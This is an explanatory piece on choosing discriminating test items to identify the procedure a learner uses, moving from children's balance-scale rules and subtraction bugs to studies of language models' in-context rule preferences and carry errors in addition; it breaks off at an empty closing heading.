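Siegler's criterion for Rule III could easily group together children who used different procedures. With six conflict problems of each type, children who always chose the greater distance would meet it, as would children who always answered "balance", although neither group was guessing. Hardiman and colleagues point out that children could also meet it by adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them, or by knowing only special cases, such as two weights balancing one weight at twice the distance.

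A child who adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums gets every example in the table above right, including 4 weights at distance 2 against 2 at distance 4, where both sums are 6. The examples separate Siegler's four rules from one another, but they cannot distinguish adding from Rule IV. A tester could tell these two apart by putting four weights on the first peg on the left and two on the second peg on the right. Both torques are 4, so the beam balances, but the sums are 5 and 4, so a child who adds answers "left". Whether an input is discriminating therefore depends on its numbers as well as the type of problem.

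Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989), in *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, gave high school students a multiple-choice test and scored it with both Siegler's original rules and an expanded set. The expanded set included addition and a "qualitative proportionality" rule, in which students judge that greater distance offsets greater weight without calculating. They found that Rule III covered several patterns and that separating them made the diagnosis more informative.

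Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, applied the method to answers that van Maanen, Been and Sijtsma had collected from 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found distinct rules, some of which differed from Siegler's. No class in this sample had acquired the correct rule, and the rules of pupils in transition were hard to identify.

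Jansen and van der Maas also analysed the answers of a neural network that McClelland had built to simulate learning on the balance scale. The latent class models did not fit these answers, and they concluded that rules could not characterise the network's behaviour. This is evidence that the method does not find rules in every data set.

Jansen and colleagues' second study, *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002), tested more than 800 people aged 5 to 19 and found both consistent and inconsistent rule use. It reports that among those aged 11 and over, one of the most common rules was "compensation", which covers two procedures. In one, the child adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums. In the other, the child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing one weight at each step, until the two sides have either equal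 weights or equal distances. Each step leaves the sum of weight and distance unchanged, so the two procedures give the same answer on every conflict problem with one pile per side.

Comparing different parts of the same test showed that individual children using Rule I or compensation were usually consistent. Children whose answers fitted Rule III sometimes switched to compensation, to Rule II or to a mixture of patterns. Pooled answers from children using different rules, or answers from one child using several rules, can therefore look like guessing.

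Rule II doesn't use distance when the weights differ, so children following it should answer conflict problems quickly. Van der Maas and Jansen found in 2003 that these children took unexpectedly long, which suggests that they were paying attention to distance even though it did not change their answers.

The answer format can also hide patterns. When Filion and Sirois asked 40 children to predict each arm's movement separately, nine of the 20 four- and five-year-olds predicted impossible movements, such as both arms going down. The usual three options would have forced these children to give a physically possible answer, which might then have looked like a guess.

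Some researchers doubt that children switch between distinct rules. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, argue that latent class analysis assumes discrete groups and that its results can depend on constraints the researcher chooses. They also cite evidence that children are more likely to answer according to an advanced rule when the difference in torque is large. This could happen if a child's sensitivity to distance grows gradually, but not if the child strictly follows one of Siegler's rules.

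It is hard to tell whether a child has changed rules or notices only large differences. In an experiment published in 2001, Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children a series of distance problems in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. A child using Rule I should answer "balance" throughout. Twenty-six children started answering correctly as the difference grew and kept doing so as it shrank. Seven others went back to "balance", but at a smaller difference than the one at which they had switched. Jansen and van der Maas took both patterns as signs of a sudden change of rule. Another 11 switched back at the same difference, as a child who noticed only large differences would.

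In a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, nine children also switched and did not switch back, so some of the 26 may have changed for reasons unrelated to distance. Schapiro and McClelland reproduced nearly all of the data with a network that learned gradually and had no explicit rules, although a few children changed more abruptly than their model did. Siegler's rules are still useful for predicting answers, but this does not show that children store them as separate rules.

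### Subtraction bugs

A balance-scale problem has only three possible answers. Written arithmetic allows far more, so a wrong answer can reveal much more about the procedure a child is using. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a computer system for diagnosing systematic errors in arithmetic. They called a precisely defined faulty version of a procedure a *bug*. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain that attributing a bug to a pupil means predicting which answers will be wrong and exactly what digits they will contain. They accepted that a bug existed only if it accounted for a whole test.

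Errors that look random may follow a simple procedure. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic was erratic. On a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the units digit. The columns, from right to left, sum to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He got 17 + 8 right, though, possibly by counting up on his fingers, so he seems to have used different procedures for small and large sums.

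A common subtraction bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top. A pupil with this bug gets 57 − 32 right because it requires no borrowing. For 52 − 37, the pupil works out 7 − 2 and 5 − 3 and writes 25 instead of 15.

The answer 25 shows that something is wrong but does not identify the bug. A pupil who borrows ten for the units column but forgets to take one from the tens column also gets 25, because 12 − 7 is 5 and 5 − 3 is 2. This happens whenever the lower units digit is five more than the upper one. The table also includes a third bug, in which the pupil copies the lower digit whenever the upper digit is zero, and a combination of two bugs.

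| Candidate procedure | 57 − 32 | 52 − 37 | 52 − 38 | 50 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 25 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Smaller from larger | 25 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Borrow without reducing the tens | 25 | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| Copy the digit under a zero | 25 | 15 | 14 | 28 |
| Borrow without reducing the tens, and copy under a zero | 25 | 25 | 24 | 28 |

Neither 52 − 38 nor 50 − 38 separates all five procedures alone, but together they do. To build a larger diagnostic test on the same principle, a computer can apply every bug and plausible combination of bugs to a pool of problems, then select problems until no two candidates give the same answers to all of them. The candidates have to include combinations because Brown and VanLehn explain many pupils' errors as several basic bugs acting together. A hundred bugs would make 4,950 pairs. The test should also include several problems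 of each kind, since a pupil who normally subtracts correctly might forget just once to reduce the tens.

Some combinations of bugs still cannot be detected from a pupil's answers. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger already writes 8 for 0 − 8, so also having the zero-copying bug would change nothing. This pupil also never borrows, so a mistake in borrowing could not appear until the first bug was corrected. Scott (1995) uses the term "bug masking" for cases in which the presence of a bug has no simple relationship to the answers.

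Brown and VanLehn report that BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, had analysed several thousand pupils' tests and that few new bugs were turning up. But a nearly complete list of bugs can still leave many pupils' errors unexplained. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

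### Pupils whose bugs change

Diagnosis is difficult partly because bugs are often unstable. In a 1990 account quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, VanLehn reports that pupils shift back and forth among bugs, which he calls *bug migration*. He attributes this to a gap in the underlying procedure, which itself stays the same. When pupils reach the gap, they improvise, possibly in a different way each time. Brown and VanLehn call this improvisation a *repair*.

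For example, a pupil may have learned to borrow but not what to do when the next digit is zero. In 305 − 148, the units column requires a borrow from the zero in the tens column. The correct answer is 157, but the pupil might try one of these repairs:

- Add ten to the units and leave the zero unchanged. The rest of the calculation then gives 167.
- Skip the zero and borrow from the 3 instead. The tens column then needs another borrow from the same digit, and the answer is 67.
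- Avoid borrowing in the units column by subtracting 5 from 8. The answer is 163.

If the pupil chose a different repair on each of two tests, a program that looked only for fixed bugs would report a change of procedure. A better test would include 352 − 147, which requires borrowing but not from a zero. If the pupil keeps answering 205 to that problem but gives different answers to 305 − 148, a gap in the procedure is a better explanation than general carelessness, which should cause errors on both problems. The same comparison can help when repeated samples from a language model disagree.

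## Testing which rule a model takes from ambiguous examples

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. This is called *in-context learning*, and it gives testers an advantage Siegler did not have with children. Testers can choose examples that fit two particular rules, so they know the main candidate procedures before the test begins. A discriminating input then shows which rule the model has taken from the examples.

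### Sentiment or topic

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used this method on GPT-3. In one of their prompts, every text with the label 1 is a positive film review and every text with the label 0 is a negative restaurant review. The labels could depend on sentiment or on topic:

| Candidate procedure | Positive film review | Negative restaurant review | Positive restaurant review | Negative film review |
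|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label by sentiment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label by topic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The examples in the prompt all come from the first two columns, which are agreement inputs, and the test items all come from the last two, which are discriminating inputs.

Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight with each label. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items, half of each discriminating kind, and repeated the test with three different sets of examples. They ran the models at a temperature of 0 and corrected for any general lean towards one label. Their measure of preference for a rule h is its *h-accuracy*, the share of test items on which the model's label f(x) matches the rule's label h(x):

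h-accuracy = (number of test items with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test items).

With only two labels and two rules that always disagree, the two h-accuracies add up to 100 per cent.

The experiments, run in January 2023, used four tasks to compare the original GPT-3 model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. In each task, the default rule is the one the data set was built for. The percentages show how often the model followed that rule, averaged over the rival rules.

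| Data set | Default rule | Rival rules | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb and Yelp reviews | Positive or negative | Topic, length, final punctuation, a word such as "food", capital letters | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, capital letters | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | Whether the first sentence implies the second | Genre, shared words, length, negation | 31.9% | 66.1% |
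| BoolQ questions | Answer yes or no | Question word, shared words, question structure, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On the last two data sets, davinci leaned towards the rival rules and text-davinci-002 towards the default. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. Results also varied by rival rule, which the averages don't show. Davinci followed sentiment on 98.3 per cent of items when the rival was final punctuation, but on 56.1 per cent when the rival was topic.

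Scores near 50 per cent, like those for CivilComments, are hard to interpret. A model that guessed would score about 50 per cent, and so would one that labelled every item 1, because each rule predicts 1 for half of the test items. Scoring the two kinds of test item separately would show whether the model labels everything 1. But every answer in a two-label test matches one of the two rules, so no single answer can show that the model is using a third rule.

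### Changing the rule

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen rule in four ways. They replaced half of the examples with ones that fit only that rule, swapped the labels 0 and 1 for meaningful words such as "long" and "short", added an instruction stating the rule, or added a short explanation to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed each rival rule on the review data:

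| Intended rule | No change | Disambiguating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Capital letters | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

All four methods moved the model from sentiment to topic, but none reliably moved it to final punctuation. Even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, the model followed sentiment on 98 per cent of the test items.

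The model may have followed sentiment only because it could not use punctuation as a cue. Si and colleagues suspect that models find some features, such as word overlap between two sentences, harder to recognise. A tester could check this by giving the model only positive reviews, with labels that depend on the final punctuation mark. If the model failed this test, the results above would be poor evidence that it prefers sentiment.

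The best method also depended on the model. Averaged over all data sets, instructions raised text-davinci-002's use of the rival rules by 24.2 percentage points but lowered davinci's by 2.4. On BoolQ, meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's use of the question word from 20.3 to 99.9 per cent, while an instruction lowered it to 16.5 per cent.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are several generations old. Later studies have applied related designs to newer models, though usually with different tasks. For example, *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) again examines text length as a feature that models may pick up from examples.

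### People and an ideal learner

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark that measures how quickly a learner finds the intended rule as it sees more examples. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label, X or Y. The label of "The researcher is in the museum", for example, could depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the location is indoors. The other feature pairs are religious leader with pronoun gender, and proper noun with negation.

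Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts of 20 examples and scored its prediction for each example given the ones before it. They compared the models with a *Bayesian oracle* and with people recruited online, using a new participant for each prompt. The oracle performs at chance until the examples determine the task and perfectly after that, so comparing a model with it distinguishes unavoidable errors from failures to use the evidence.

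The examples should determine the rule quickly. After the first one, two candidates remain, one for each feature. A later example separates them if exactly one feature has changed from the first example. If the features vary independently and each is present half the time, this happens with probability one half. The chance that the rule is still undetermined after n examples is therefore (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in 16 after five examples and about one in 500,000 after 20.

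Every model was much less accurate than the oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, was more accurate than the human participants, but Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman performance because the participants may have become tired or distracted.

People have default rules too. In another experiment, participants saw two examples that fitted both rules and an instruction with the relevant feature blanked out. Their accuracy was around 50 per cent on most tasks but 100 per cent when the intended feature was negation, possibly because negation stands out to people.

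Training can improve a model's use of such evidence. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, but training on similar prompts without the ambiguity did not improve davinci's performance.

### Add or multiply

One well-chosen example can be enough to settle the rule. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built prompts with exactly one such example to test methods that estimate which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Their pairs of rules are useful templates for discriminating inputs:

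| First rule / second rule | Ambiguous example | Disambiguating example | Test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter / odd letter out | aaba → b | kikk → k / i | ooop → o / p |
| Add two letters / double the letters | aa → aaaa | vvv → vvvvv / vvvvvv | i → iii / ii |
| True if "like" / true if a city | like [city] → True | like [animal] → True / False | love [city] → False / True |
| True if the verb ends in -ing / true if the first word is "The" | The [noun] [verb]-ing → True | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True / False | The [noun] [past-tense verb] → False / True |

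In a fifth pair, one rule is whether a sentence contains an adjective and the other is whether it is in title case. In each row, the answer to the disambiguating example determines the right answer to the test item. For instance, if vvv becomes vvvvv, only adding fits, so i should become iii.

The add-or-multiply pair makes it easy to generate new items. Adding m letters to a string of length n gives the same result as multiplying its length by k only when n + m = kn, or n = m/(k − 1). Adding two and doubling therefore agree only on strings of two letters, and a string of any other length is a discriminating input. The answers also give more information than a two-label test because they can match neither rule, as turning i into iiii would.

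Ye and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the tasks and then tested them. Without the disambiguating example, Gemma-2-2B chose the third letter rather than the odd one out on about 98 per cent of items. On another task, it went by the word "like" every time. It was less consistent on add-or-multiply, where it multiplied on 65.5 per cent of items and added on the rest. Fine-tuning may have influenced these default choices.

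Deleting the decisive example should change the answer more than deleting any other. For Gemma-2-2B, it did so in 92.2 per cent of add-or-multiply prompts but in only about half of the prompts in the other four tasks. The defaults help explain the lower figure. Each rule was correct in half of the prompts, so a model with a strong default often got the right answer without the decisive example.

### More examples are not always more evidence

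Adding examples helps only if they distinguish between the candidate rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with the pairs Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, which fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only the largest-city rule. If the next country is the United States, the capital rule predicts Washington and the largest-city rule predicts New York.

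In one experiment, Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. They drew the examples either from an ambiguous set, in which several rules could explain the pairing, or from an identifying set of distinctive national sports. The test questions came from the same list in both conditions. Accuracy, averaged over five runs of 100 prompts, was as follows:

| Examples in prompt | Qwen3-30B: ambiguous | Qwen3-30B: identifying | Qwen3-235B: ambiguous | Qwen3-235B: identifying |
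|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |

Going from two to eight ambiguous examples barely improved the smaller model's accuracy and lowered the larger model's. In a second task, which paired companies with people such as their founders, the larger model was 84.5 per cent accurate with eight identifying examples and 64.8 per cent accurate with ambiguous ones.

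These figures do not show which rule the models followed when they were wrong, because Tong and colleagues scored only the intended answer. The two sets also contained different facts, so ambiguity may not have been the only difference between them.

A second experiment avoids that problem by using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, which keep only the remainder after division by 17. All three operations give 0 for the pair (0, 0), so it is an agreement input. They give three different answers on 242 of the 289 possible pairs. Tong and colleagues assumed that each example showed the right answer 95 per cent of the time and otherwise one of the 16 wrong ones at random. An example showing the correct sum for one of the 242 pairs then multiplies the odds of addition over either rival by 0.95/(0.05/16), or 304, while any number of (0, 0) examples leaves the odds unchanged.

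Small networks trained on this task showed the same dependence. With eight examples, their average error was 45.2 per cent when a quarter of the examples were identifying and 6.3 per cent when all were.

### Variation over items and variation over samples

The split of 34.5 to 65.5 per cent on add-or-multiply is a split over test items. It does not show whether the model would give the same answer if asked about the same item again. Suppose another model, sampled once on each of many items, follows rule A in 70 per cent of its answers and rule B in 30 per cent. It might always use A on 70 per cent of the items and always use B on the rest. Or it might have a 70 per cent chance of using A on every item. Only repeated samples of the same item can separate these explanations:

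| Observation, assuming no slips | One fixed rule per item | 70/30 mixture on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Answers following rule A, over all items | 70% | 70% |
| Two samples of an item follow the same rule | 100% | 58% |
| Ten samples of an item all follow the same rule | 100% | 2.8% |

The 58 per cent is 0.7² + 0.3². Intermediate cases are possible too, with a mixing weight that varies from item to item.

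Testing at a temperature of 0 can also hide the mixture, because it shows only the model's most likely answer. If the model slightly favoured rule A on every item, every answer would follow A. Text-davinci-002's 99.1 per cent preference for sentiment over punctuation could therefore reflect near-certainty on each review or a lean of only 60 to 40. A 70/30 split at a temperature of 0 would show that the favoured rule differs between items, but not how strongly the model favours it on each one.

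Changing the examples in a prompt can also change the answer, so repeated samples should keep them fixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a Russian question meant to be about how long crows incubate their eggs. The model gave the number of eggs when the prompt contained no examples, the breeding season when it contained one, and the incubation period when it contained two. Because these answers came from three different prompts, they are not evidence of a mixture on any one prompt.

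None of the main studies in this section reports repeated samples of the same prompt. Si and colleagues changed the examples between their three runs, and Tong and colleagues drew new prompts for each of their five runs. Tamkin and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to the correct answers but reported average accuracy, and Ye and colleagues reported shares of items. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that responses in its rule-following tasks can be multimodal, clustering around more than one answer. These clusters are evidence of a mixture on one item only if they come from the same prompt.

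Two other studies come closer by examining the probabilities behind a single answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences that fit several formulas. For example, the next number after 7, 11, 15 is 19 if the formula is 4x + 3, starting from x = 1, but 15 if it is the bitwise OR of 3x and 3, starting from x = 2.

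Bartsch and colleagues asked models for the next number and the formula in separate prompts, at a temperature of 0. The two answers were consistent 66.9 per cent of the time for text-davinci-003, 74.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82.2 per cent for GPT-4. Choosing valid answers at random would have produced consistent pairs between 8.5 and 15.2 per cent of the time. The models therefore tended to favour the same rule in both prompts.

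Yet when Bartsch and colleagues examined text-davinci-003's probabilities for the next number, the valid alternatives almost always ranked above every wrong answer. This suggests that more than one rule influenced the model on the same item, though a ranking does not show how much each rule contributed. The output 15 is also ambiguous, since a model could produce it by repeating the last number.

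*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured the probabilities of competing answers directly. One prompt contained addition examples with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, 20 of each, followed by a new sum such as 91 + 83. Across four sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The models therefore mixed tasks within a single item, but the prompts encouraged this by including examples of different tasks. The mixing may not occur when every example fits both rules.

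A tester can read the answer probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly when the model answers immediately with a word or a number. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it may settle on a rule during that reasoning, and the probabilities of the final answer then depend on what it wrote. The tester then has to sample many complete responses to the same prompt to find the mixing weight.

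## Testing how language models handle carries in addition

People adding on paper work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model that answers immediately writes the sum from left to right, so for 147 + 255 it must start with the 4 of 402. That digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and causes another carry into the hundreds. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a rule for how models anticipate carries and designed discriminating inputs to test it.

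### One digit of lookahead

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry into that column, with c₀ = 0. Exact addition then gives

result digit = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, and cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ)/10⌋.

Finding the carry into the hundreds exactly can therefore require every column to the right. Under the *one-digit-lookahead hypothesis*, the model uses only the digits in the next column and ignores any carry into that column. Its estimate of cᵢ is one of two values,

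⌊tᵢ₋₁/10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max)/10⌋,

where c_max is the largest carry that could arrive, ⌊9k/10⌋ when adding k numbers. If the two values differ, the hypothesis says that the model picks one at random, with equal chances.

With two numbers, c_max is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, and both ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋ are 1. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the correct sum, 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the estimate is either 0 or 1 and the first digit is either 3 or 4. Nine is the only ambiguous total for two digits, because a lower total never produces a carry and a higher one always does.

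An illustration in the same paper implies a slightly different rule, in which a model that computes a total of 9 predicts no carry and writes 3. This rule is a separate candidate with different predictions.

### Five sets of problems

Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 problems, each adding two three-digit numbers:

| Set | Carries | Example | Sum of tens digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 |
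| 2 | From the units to the tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 |
| 3 | From the units, cascading to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 |
| 4 | From the tens digits themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 |
| 5 | None, although the tens digits sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 |

Four candidate procedures predict these first digits:

| Candidate procedure | 246 + 155 | 252 + 163 | 256 + 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
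| Full carrying | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lookahead, random choice at 9 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Lookahead, no carry at 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No carrying | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Identifying the random-choice version requires measuring accuracy over many problems, because it can give either answer when the tens digits sum to 9. It should get about half of the first digits right in both set 3 and set 5, while the version that assumes no carry should get none right in set 3 and all right in set 5.

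The table compares the predicted accuracy on the first digit with the results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two models that write numbers one digit at a time:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full carrying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lookahead, random choice at 9 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Lookahead, no carry at 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
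| No carrying | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% | 71% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 99% | 81% | 99% | 86% |

The errors occur almost entirely where the random-choice version predicts them. As with a child's subtraction bug, the rule can be used to predict which problems will go wrong. If the model were generally error-prone, its errors would have been spread over all five sets. A model that assumed no carry would have failed throughout set 3.

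But both models do better than the random-choice version predicts. Flipping a fair coin would give 40 to 60 correct answers out of 100 about 95 per cent of the time, and the lowest score here is 71.

Random guessing with a fixed bias doesn't explain the scores either. If a model carried with probability p whenever the tens digits summed to 9, it would be right with probability p in set 3, where a carry is needed, and 1 − p in set 5, where it isn't. Its two accuracies would then add up to about 100 per cent, but Mistral's add up to 148 per cent and Gemma's to 167 per cent. The units digits determine whether a carry is needed in these sets, so they must influence the first digit of the models' answers, which couldn't happen under strict one-digit lookahead.

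Mistral could be carrying fully on 48 per cent of the problems in sets 3 and 5 and guessing on the rest, which would fit its average accuracy. For Gemma, the figure would be 67 per cent.

The models might also be estimating the rough size of the sum, as one of the two paths that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Every sum in set 3 is a round hundred or at most eight above one, and every sum in set 5 is at most ten below one. A slightly inaccurate estimate could easily fall on the wrong side. Pairs of problems with the same sum would separate this explanation from lookahead:

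| Problem | Sum | Sum of tens digits | First digit under lookahead with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 152 | 398 | 9 | 3 or 4 |
| 249 + 149 | 398 | 8 | 3 |
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 9 | 3 or 4 |
| 250 + 151 | 401 | 10 | 4 |

If only the size of the sum matters, the problems in each pair should be equally difficult. If the model uses lookahead, only the problems whose tens digits sum to 9 should be difficult.

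Mistral got the first digit right in every problem in Set 2. If those problems were drawn at random, about 20 of them have tens digits that sum to 8 and a carry from the units, as in 249 + 149. With a one-in-four chance of error on each of those 20, Mistral would get them all right only about once in 300 attempts. Set 2 therefore already provides some evidence for lookahead, with some influence from the units digits when the tens digits sum to 9, over a rough estimate alone.

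### The 97.4 per cent prediction

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the models on 5,000 problems with operands between 100 and 899. They note that two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and that the lookahead rule is certain about 18 of them. They therefore predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4 per cent, on the first digit. The observed figures were:

| Model | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example |
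|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 97.5% |

They describe the match as almost exact, but the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally common. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only one sums to 0 and ten sum to 9. With uniformly distributed digits, the rule requires a guess in 10 per cent of problems, so its predicted accuracy is 95 per cent. Requiring a three-digit result, as the data set does, barely changes this.

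With 5,000 problems, chance would usually move the result by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. Only Mistral's 94.6 per cent is that close to the corrected prediction. The other three figures are too high for a model that guesses whenever the tens digits sum to 9. This agrees with the results on sets 3 and 5.

Mistral's accuracy on the five sets would imply an overall accuracy of about 97.4 per cent. It scored 94.6 per cent on the larger data set with the same prompt format, so it must have made errors there that the smaller sets did not reveal.

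Baeumel and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60 to 40 preference for one digit into about 98 to 2, so "random" here describes how errors are spread over problems. Nobody has shown that the answer to a single problem varies between samples. For Mistral and Gemma, a tester could check this by reading the probabilities of 3 and 4 as the first digit of 147 + 255.

### More numbers and longer tokens

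Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more totals are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry from the units could be from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The rule therefore gives a first digit of 8 or 9, and the correct sum is 901.

With uniform digits, a fraction (k − 1)/10 of tens totals is ambiguous when adding k numbers, for k up to ten. Guessing on those gives an accuracy of 1 − (k − 1)/20. The table compares this with the original prediction and with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit when the prompt contained no worked example:

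| Numbers added | Original prediction | Prediction with uniform digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

Baeumel and colleagues treat their prediction as an upper limit and report a closer match when the prompt includes one worked example. They suspect the models fall below this limit on longer lists because the training data contained few such problems.

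The decline is weak evidence for lookahead, because almost any explanation predicts that adding more numbers is harder. Limited lookahead also cannot explain the whole decline. With seven numbers, 60 per cent of tens totals are ambiguous, so a model that got every ambiguous problem wrong and every other problem right would score 40 per cent, but Gemma scored 35.7 per cent. A sharper test would compare four-number sums whose tens digits total 28, which is ambiguous, with sums whose tens digits total 24, which is not.

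Llama-3-8B got every first digit right in sets 3 and 5. It usually writes three digits as a single token, so it produces the whole answer to these problems at once. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits sum to 9, so a carry from the tens passes through them and changes the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply in problems like this, but not when the hundreds digits alone summed to at least 10.

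This suggests that Llama-3 also looks only one digit past the token it is writing. But the six-digit test had no equivalent of set 5, such as 111,342 + 111,614 = 222,956, where the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens digits produce no carry. Without such problems, the test cannot show whether Llama-3 guesses about the carry when the hundreds digits sum to 9 or always omits it.

### Carry errors in larger models

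Carry errors also occur in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were what the researchers call *close carry* errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

Bie and colleagues look at the first wrong digit from the left. They count the error as a close carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, or if it is one too low and that column sums to 10. These sums include the incoming carry, so the category is broader than the cases in which one-digit lookahead cannot determine the carry. For example, it would include writing 4 instead of 3 as the first digit of 249 + 149, where the tens digits sum to 8 and the incoming carry makes 9.

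When long random numbers are added, about 19 per cent of columns are close carries, and in just over half of those columns the digits themselves sum to 9. If one-digit lookahead caused all of these errors, they would all occur in columns whose digits sum to 9. If the models were misjudging totals near ten, the errors would also occur in the other close carries. Bie and colleagues do not report this split, but anyone with their data could calculate it.

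They tested whether errors at different close carries are independent. If they are, and a model has the same chance p of error at each one, its probability of solving a problem with n close carries is (1 − p)ⁿ, ignoring other mistakes. With p at 2 per cent and n at 15, the probability is about 74 per cent.

Bie and colleagues compared this model's predictions with the number of close carries that language models handled correctly before their first error, on problems with exactly 15 close carries. The predictions often matched well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several language models were less likely to err at the last close carry. The pattern fits occasional errors in a single procedure. However, like the results on the five carry sets, it describes variation across problems and positions, not across repeated answers to the same prompt.

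### A bag of heuristics

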